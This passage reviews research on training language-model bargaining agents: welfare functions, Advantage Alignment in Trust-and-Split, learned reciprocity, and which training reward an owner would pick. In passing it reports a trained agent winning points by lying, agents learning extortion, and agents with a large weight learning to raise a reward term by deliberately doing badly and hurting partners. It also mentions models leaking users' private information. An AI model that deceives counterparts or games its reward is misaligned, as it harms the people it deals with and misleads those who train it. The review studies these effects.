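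Accepting only a fixed set of welfare functions limits how much a partner can take. Suppose A and B again divide ten units, each worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If A's agent accepts any split that maximizes the sum, the product or the minimum of their points, and B insists on the minimum, A gets 6.67 points, compared with 10 under the product and 20 under the sum. But if B demands nine of the ten units, no function in the set supports that split, and A's agent can treat the demand as defection. This protection depends on A's agent knowing B's true values.

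The agents' owners could also agree on a welfare function in advance, but Stastny and colleagues expect this to become impractical as systems grow more complex. Picking at random from the functions that both players accept doesn't solve the problem either, because the players will disagree about the probabilities and have to bargain over those.

### Advantage Alignment

Tit-for-tat agents follow a switching rule that a designer wrote by hand. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, changed the learning rule instead, so that agents learn when to reciprocate. The method uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better an agent's points turn out after it than they do on average. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment makes agent 1's action in round t more likely in proportion to

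A¹ₜ + β · γ · A²ₜ · (γ · A¹ₜ₋₁ + γ² · A¹ₜ₋₂ + …),

where A¹ and A² are the advantages of the agent and its partner.

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in this round, as in ordinary training.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in this round. It is positive if what happened was good for the partner.
- The sum in brackets adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes recent rounds count for more.
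- β sets the strength of the whole added term. At zero, only ordinary training remains.

The bracket is positive when the agent has been doing well, and the rule then reinforces actions that are good for the partner. If the agent has been doing badly, the bracket is negative and the rule reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

This follows from Duque and colleagues' assumption that the partner picks an action more often the more it expects to gain from it in the long run. The agent should therefore make later rounds rewarding for the partner if earlier rounds went well for the agent, to encourage the partner to repeat what it did, and unrewarding if they went badly.

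Piche and colleagues set β to 2 and γ to 0.96 in Trust-and-Split, and divided points by 100 before computing advantages. If an agent holds the losing hand and its partner claims all ten coins, claiming none instead of ten loses the agent 5 points and gains its partner 50. When the bracket is 0.2, each of the partner's points counts for 2 × 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.38 of one of the agent's own. Counting only this round, claiming none is then 14 points better than claiming ten, but it is 24 points worse when the bracket is −0.2. The two claims are equally good when the bracket is about 0.05.

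The rule therefore acts like a prosocial weight that changes with the history of the game. Inequity aversion can also make the weight on the partner's payoff negative, but its sign depends on who is ahead. In Advantage Alignment, the sign depends on whether the agent has done better than it usually does, so an agent can be behind its partner and still reward the partner.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for more than two agents that adds one term for each partner, with the same bracketed expression in every term. An agent that one partner has cheated therefore has the same reason to hurt all its partners, unless it learns some other way to tell them apart.

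### Advantage Alignment in Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with this rule, again from eight random starting points. The agents played against copies of themselves, and in about half of the games the copy was an earlier version. The table gives the trained agents' average points per round, followed by their partners'.

| Partner | Trust-and-Split | Split No-Comm |
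|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 41.6 / 41.6 | 109.8 / 109.8 |
| Greedy agent | 26.2 / 30.0 | 82.0 / 86.5 |
| Always cooperative agent | 44.9 / 37.1 | 134 / 102.7 |

The cooperative partner in Trust-and-Split is an agent trained on the summed reward, and in Split No-Comm it is a script.

Against a greedy agent in Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 1.3 points less than the 27.5 that a greedy agent earned. This shortfall was 10 points for agents trained on the summed reward. In Split No-Comm, it was 0.5 points for Advantage Alignment and 14.2 for the scripted cooperator. However, pairs trained with Advantage Alignment earned only 41.6 points each, compared with 49.9 for pairs trained on the summed reward.

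The agents also took advantage of unconditional cooperators but gained little by it. They scored 44.9 points with a summed-reward agent, 5 fewer than such an agent scores with its own copy, and their partner lost nearly 13. A greedier agent scores 50.6 with the same partner. The agents neither cooperated fully with a generous partner nor exploited it efficiently, though an owner might have hoped for one or the other.

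Partners score more against an Advantage Alignment agent by cooperating than by being greedy. A summed-reward agent gets 37.1 points a round, and a greedy agent gets 30.0. Piche and colleagues checked this by freezing the Advantage Alignment agents and training a new selfish learner against them. The learner could not exploit them and learned to cooperate, whereas the same method had produced an agent that won most of the points against GPT-OSS-120B by lying. In one recorded game, an Advantage Alignment agent responded to a greedy claim with its own greedy claim, then cooperated again two rounds later, after its partner had done so.

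The averages cover eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two earned the usual 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46. Piche and colleagues report that in the failed runs the models' language deteriorated until they often broke the required answer format. An owner who trains a single agent this way would need to test whether it learned greedy play.

The method also depends on the choice of β. When Piche and colleagues removed the added term, every run became greedy, and the result is much the same if β is too small. If β is too large, agents learn to raise the added term by doing badly themselves and hurting their partners, because a negative bracket multiplied by a negative advantage for the partner is positive. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest β that reliably moved training away from greed, and needed a different value for each game.

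Practice against earlier versions of themselves helped agents in Split No-Comm, where those trained without it earned only 82.7 points, but it made no clear difference in Trust-and-Split. In Trust-and-Split, agents needed the comparison with games that began from the same random draw, and they earned 27.0 points without it. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in either of the coin and item games.

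All these results come from one family of models. Piche and colleagues tried the same prompt and settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, in Trust-and-Split. In all three runs, the model's outputs became increasingly random after about 400 training steps, and then malformed. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so the method may still work there, but it doesn't transfer without further work.

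### Reciprocity learned from the agent's own payoff

Two 2026 studies obtained cooperation without a welfare function or the access to the partner's rewards that Advantage Alignment needs during training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on their own payoff in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn player with a fixed probability of cooperating in the first round and a fixed probability for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told whom they were facing.

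The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they defected if Weis and colleagues told them who the opponent was or trained them only against other learners. Agents that meet many kinds of player without labels have to work out during each game what the player is like and adapt to it, and this ability made cooperation possible.

Weis and colleagues studied the process in stages to see why. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion: it gave the adapting agent just enough reason to cooperate while taking the larger share itself. When they then trained two extortionate agents against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

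The middle step shows a risk for bargaining agents. An agent that always plays its best response to what it sees is easy to steer, and a counterpart can learn how by training against a frozen copy of it. Cooperation appeared only after both sides had learned to extort and continued learning.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, kept the switch between a cooperative and a punishing policy but removed the need to know the partner's payoff. The agent learns to estimate its own long-run payoff from each pair of moves. To guess what a pair of moves is worth to its partner, it applies the same estimate with the roles reversed. The cooperative policy adds this guess to the agent's own estimated payoff, and the punishing policy subtracts it. A second model predicts how the partner will respond to each move.

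Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent detects defection by adding up what the partner gained by departing from cooperation, whereas Morri and colleagues' agent adds up what it has lost itself, compared with what it expected from a cooperative partner. If its total loss passes a threshold, Morri and colleagues' agent punishes for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

Without the switch, a selfish learner exploited the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent earned 0.7 a round and the learner 3.7. With the switch, the two together earned 5.99 of a possible 6, even when the agent was still learning both of its policies. Two copies of the selfish learner together earned only 2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10 and does best by naming slightly less than the other, the pair earned 16.8 of a possible 20 when both were learning, and 19.3 when the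 agent had trained beforehand.

The switch helped less in a game where two players have to clean a river so that apples will grow. The always cooperative agent and its selfish partner earned 18 points together, and the switching pair earned 16, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The difficulty in that game was dividing up the work, which more punishment doesn't solve.

Reversing the roles suits games in which both players want the same things. Morri and colleagues also tested games with unequal payoffs, but the players still ranked the outcomes the same way. In the earlier example, where A prefers hats and B prefers books, A's agent would assume that B likes hats as much as A does. B could not mislead the agent by misstating his values, but the agent would already have them wrong and might keep books that B wants far more than A does.

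## Which reward an owner would choose for an agent it deploys

Suppose two owners care only about their own points, and each must choose a training reward before their agents meet. The points an owner gets from a reward depend on the other owner's choice, so the owners are playing a game whose moves are rewards. The averages that Piche and colleagues measured in Trust-and-Split are enough to specify that game.

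### Three choices in Trust-and-Split

The table gives the row owner's points per round, with the best choice against each counterpart in bold. Advantage Alignment keeps the agent's own reward and changes the learning rule, but to an owner it is a third option.

| Owner's agent | Against summed reward | Against own reward (greedy) | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
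| Own reward (greedy) | **50.6** | **27.5** | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | **41.6** |

With only the first two rewards available, the owners face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Training an agent on its own reward earns more whatever the other owner picks, yet two such greedy agents get 27.5 points each, while two summed-reward agents get 49.9. Choosing own reward gains an owner only 0.7 points against a summed-reward agent but 10 against a greedy one. Once more than about 7 percent of counterparts are greedy, most of the expected gain comes from avoiding losses to greedy agents.

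If a greedy agent lost its owner only 1 point a round in repeat business, an owner would do best to choose the summed reward when all other owners chose it too. But owners would still switch back to the greedy reward if they expected more than about 3 percent of counterparts to be greedy.

If owners can also choose Advantage Alignment, the game has two stable outcomes. If everyone is greedy, an owner who switches to Advantage Alignment gets 26.2 instead of 27.5. If everyone uses Advantage Alignment, an owner who switches to greed gets 30.0 instead of 41.6. In a mixed population, an agent using Advantage Alignment scores 1.3 points less than a greedy agent would against each greedy counterpart and 11.6 more against each counterpart using Advantage Alignment. It therefore scores higher on average once about a tenth of the population uses Advantage Alignment. This threshold is calculated from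 the measured averages, and Piche and colleagues did not simulate such a population.

Reciprocal agents also protect unconditional cooperators. In a population of only summed-reward and Advantage Alignment agents, Advantage Alignment earns the most when summed-reward agents make up less than 47 percent, the summed reward earns the most between 47 and 91 percent, and greed earns the most above 91 percent. Greed earns the least until summed-reward agents make up about two thirds.

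The companion game, Split No-Comm, lacks this protection. An Advantage Alignment agent earned more there than the scripted cooperator would have against every type of counterpart: 134 to 127.5 against the cooperator, 82.0 to 68.3 against a greedy agent, and 109.8 to 102.7 against another Advantage Alignment agent. An owner in that game therefore has no reason to choose unconditional cooperation.

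### Differences between training runs

The Prisoner's Dilemma part of the table is reliable, because the pairs without an Advantage Alignment agent varied little across the eight training runs. The rest is less certain. When Advantage Alignment agents played their own copies, the standard deviation across runs was 8.5 points, because two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If both relevant gaps are really two standard errors less favourable to reciprocity than measured, reciprocity is the better choice only when at least about 29 percent of the population is reciprocal.

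Piche and colleagues also paired agents by run, so the 41.6 comes from agents playing copies of themselves. Two owners would train their agents separately, and one might end up with a greedy agent. Suppose that a quarter of runs produce greedy agents, and that agents from the other runs cooperate with each other as well as they do with their own copies. Owners who didn't test their agents would then average about 38 points with each other, and the break-even share would rise to 13 percent. Owners who discarded greedy agents before deployment could expect about 46 points.

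Agents from different good runs have not been tested together and might not cooperate that well. Trust-and-Split at least has a single best division for them to agree on, unlike the concert game, where agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate.

The two failed runs may also explain the apparent exploitation of cooperators. If agents from those runs treated summed-reward agents roughly as greedy agents do, then agents from the six good runs and their summed-reward partners earned about 43 points each.

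### The same choice in a demand game

Two greedy agents still share the coins in Trust-and-Split, but they get nothing in a demand game, so their owners face a different choice. Consider three agents. The first yields, claiming whatever its partner leaves, as a sum-trained agent does once it has learned its partner's claim. The second always claims 0.9, and the third always claims 0.5. Assume that two yielding agents end up with half each.

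| Owner's agent | Against one that yields | Against one that claims 0.9 | Against one that claims 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always claims 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Always claims 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best reply to a greedy agent is now to yield. With only the first two agents available, this is the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to hold firm while the other yields, but both lose if neither does. In a population of those two types, claiming 0.9 does better than the alternative until 80 percent of agents do it, at which point everyone averages 0.18.

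A population that always claims 0.5 keeps greedy agents out, because they earn nothing in it. But yielding agents earn as much as the rest of that population, so their share can drift upwards. Once it passes five ninths, claiming 0.9 again earns more than claiming 0.5.

An agent trained on its own payoff also yields to a counterpart that never changes its claim. In this game, a side has the advantage if the other expects it not to adapt, and an owner can try to use the reward to give its agent that advantage.

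### When a distorted reward earns its owner more

Economists have studied this as the evolution of preferences. In their models, people act rationally on whatever preferences they have, and preferences that lead to higher real payoffs become more common. An owner who chooses a training reward to raise their own payoff faces the same problem. *What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2002) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work on commitment.

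Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that whether evolution favours altruists depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Actions are complements if one player doing more makes it worthwhile for the other to do more, and substitutes if it makes it worthwhile for the other to do less.

Suppose two players' efforts are complements, and a player who chooses effort x while the other chooses y earns x × (6 + 0.8y − x). Selfish players both choose 5 and earn 25. If player 1's agent has a prosocial weight of 0.25 and player 2 knows it, the agent chooses 5.85 and player 2 responds by raising effort to 5.34. Player 1 then earns 25.9 and player 2 earns 28.5, so both gain from the agent's prosocial weight, but player 2 gains more. If player 2 doesn't know about the weight and stays at 5, the agent chooses 5.67 and earns 24.6, which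 is less than a selfish agent would earn.

Heifetz and colleagues proved a much more general result. A small distortion of a player's objective has two effects on his real payoff. The direct effect, through his own action, is negligible because he was already at his best action and barely moves from it. The indirect effect, through the other player's response, is usually not negligible. So in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it raises his real payoff. That amount can be negative, so in some games a little spite helps and a little altruism hurts.

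Their proof assumes smooth payoffs, but payoffs in a demand game drop abruptly when the claims exceed the surplus. A prosocial weight therefore doesn't change an agent's best response to a known claim.

When an agent is uncertain about its partner's claim, its expected payoff no longer drops abruptly as its own claim rises, so the general result applies. Suppose again that an agent trains against claims spread evenly between 0 and 1. A selfish agent claims 0.5. An agent with a weight of −0.25, which counts its partner's gain as a loss, claims 0.545. Against strangers it averages 0.248, only slightly less than the selfish agent's 0.25. Against a counterpart that has learned its claim and takes what is left, it gets 0.545 instead of 0.5. The owner gains from a spiteful agent because claims in a demand game are substitutes, meaning that a higher claim by one side leads the other to claim less.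 If both owners deploy such agents and neither agent adapts, the claims add up to 1.09 and both owners get nothing.

Inequity aversion is a milder commitment. An agent known to refuse small shares gets better offers, but its refusal threshold stays below one half, so two such agents always have some split that both would accept. An owner could instead write a reward that makes the agent refuse any share below 0.8. The agent then gets a larger share if the counterpart knows about the threshold and gives way, but it gets nothing if the other owner has done the same.

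### Whether the counterpart can see the reward

All of these gains depend on the counterpart reacting to the agent's reward, or to behaviour that reveals it. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* cites two earlier results that evolution does not lead players away from the game's ordinary equilibrium when they have no information about each other's preferences. Partial information can be enough for distorted preferences to survive. In an example by Heifetz and colleagues, they survived for almost all parameter values, whether players saw each other's preferences only some of the time, with noise, or through costly signals.

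Visibility also helps agents escape wasteful play. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* summarises an argument by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007). If a population earns less than it could, newcomers can copy incumbents' behaviour when they meet one and cooperate fully when they recognise another newcomer. They earn the same as incumbents in the first case and more in the second, so they spread.

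In a demand game, players in a population that mixes claims of 0.7 and 0.3 earn 0.3 on average because many deals fail. Newcomers who recognise each other and both claim 0.5 would earn 0.5 with each other and 0.3 against everyone else. This argument implies that failed deals would disappear, but it doesn't determine the split between, say, buyers and sellers, because every exact split already uses the whole surplus.

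How much a signal reveals about the other player's preferences matters more than how often players receive it. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals preferences can upset a stable outcome even if players rarely receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal leaves every strict equilibrium stable, however often players receive it. In a strict equilibrium, such as an even split in the demand game, any player who changes action alone does worse.

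Counterparts may also ignore an agent's preferences. When *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds players who commit to a fixed action whatever the other's preferences are, altruism is no longer the only stable outcome in the kind of game that Bester and Güth studied. In a demand game, for example, a counterpart trained to refuse anything below 0.8 gets nothing from an agent that always claims 0.5. A fixed action is also simpler than working out a best response, so the study penalises complexity. In a single game, this penalty favours the fixed action that selfish players would have chosen. Across many different games, a large enough penalty for storing a separate action for each one makes agents with a general concern for others stable again. A bargaining agent that meets many kinds of deal is closer to the case with many games.

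An agent's reward is usually private, but its counterparts can observe how it behaves. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents learned which partners were prosocial by playing them. A counterpart that trains against a frozen copy of the agent learns even more, because it can adapt to everything the agent does.

An owner can also keep a selfish reward but misstate the payoffs that go into it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan modelled users who enter their parameters into learning agents, which then play a repeated game for them. They found that users generally have an incentive to misreport to their own agents. In a demand game, an owner can gain by overstating his fallback, which is what he gets if there is no deal. If he reports a fallback of 0.6, his agent won't take less than 0.6, and a counterpart that is still learning will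 come down to 0.4. If the other owner also reports 0.6, the agents never agree, and neither owner has the fallback he reported.

### What researchers trained in 2026

Several projects in 2026 trained language models to bargain and rewarded each model for its own side's gain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over products from an Amazon price dataset. The buyer's reward is its budget minus the price, divided by its budget minus the seller's cost. With a budget of 100 and a cost of 60, a price of 70 earns 0.75. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

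The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Many talks then ended in deadlock until the buyer learned to combine low opening offers with persuasion and timely concessions. Liu and colleagues report that it captured more surplus than models over ten times its size, and that it stayed effective against stronger sellers it had not trained with and against hostile sellers.

Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research write in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) that a friendly general-purpose model may volunteer its user's private information and concede at the first sign of resistance. To fix this, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bargaining and scheduling task. When it played the buyer, the share of its opening offers below the target price rose from 3 to 78 percent. A single combined model averaged 0.627 of the available utility across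 the six tasks, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). Skills transferred between games with similar structures but not to games with unrelated ones.

The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* also trained on their own utility, and were then tested against two buyer models not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The best 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.601, up from 0.525 before training. But one small seller, trained at a very high learning rate, made most of its gain against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners. On used-car sales, which were left out of training, only two of the eight trained sellers improved by a clearly measurable amount. Each seller also comes from a single training run, so the results don't show how much scores vary by chance between runs.

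An own-payoff reward can still produce a soft bargainer if it penalizes failure. These sellers lost 0.3 for every failed negotiation, so failing to agree was worse for them than the worst possible contract. In a demand game, an agent offered 0.1 by a counterpart that might settle for an even split should hold out if it thinks the chance of an even split is above 20 percent. A penalty of 0.3 for failure raises that threshold to 50 percent, close to the 60 percent threshold for an agent with a prosocial weight of 0.25.

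*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tension between winning surplus and closing deals. Fine-tuning models on examples of bargaining roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deals but gave up some of the surplus. The paper attributes this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances.

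They also ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models without extra training. The model that opened most aggressively and then conceded step by step had the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. The buyer that conceded most readily had the lowest share and the lowest deal rate.

*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on examples of an agent arguing for cooperation whatever its opponents did, leaving out examples that reasoned about retaliation. The experiments used a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two teams of five each debate and then vote. Putting one fine-tuned agent on a team with four unmodified ones raised the team's rate of voting to cooperate from 24.8 to 62.2 percent. When the agent could vote but not argue, the rate was 38 percent, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

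In this game, a team facing a defecting team loses 6 points a round if it cooperates and 3 if it defects. Some rounds count for more, so over a whole game against constant defection, a team would lose 150 points by always cooperating and 75 by always defecting. But the two teams' total would be 0 if it always cooperated and −150 if it always defected. Unconditional cooperation therefore makes sense for someone who values the total, such as a designer responsible for every agent in a system. An owner who keeps only one team's points would not choose it unless persuasion also changed the other team's behaviour, and agents in this game can persuade only their teammates.

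### The counterparts a welfare-trained agent would meet

These are research projects, and companies may train the negotiators they deploy differently, or only prompt them. If these projects are a guide, though, a welfare-trained agent would meet two kinds of counterpart: general-purpose models that concede too easily, and specialised ones that open with extreme offers and concede late. An agent trained on almost any reward does well against the general-purpose models. The specialised ones do the most damage to an agent trained on the sum of both sides' payoffs, because the price only moves money between the sides and doesn't change that sum.

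In the bicycle example, the seller would sell for 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. Suppose the buyer opens at 61. A seller trained on the sum gets a reward of 40 at any price from 60 to 100, so it has no reason to haggle. A seller trained on the product gets 39 at a price of 61 and 400 at a price of 80. It should hold out for 80 if it thinks the buyer is more than about 10 percent likely to agree, compared with 5 percent for a selfish seller. The product-trained seller also has to know that the buyer would pay 100, which a trained buyer will try to hide.

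Advantage Alignment, the safest choice in Trust-and-Split, needs many rounds with the same partner. The haggling projects trained their agents on separate deals, where a buyer who takes too much in one deal faces no consequences in the next. An owner who expects one-off deals with such buyers can't count on a tenth of them to reciprocate.
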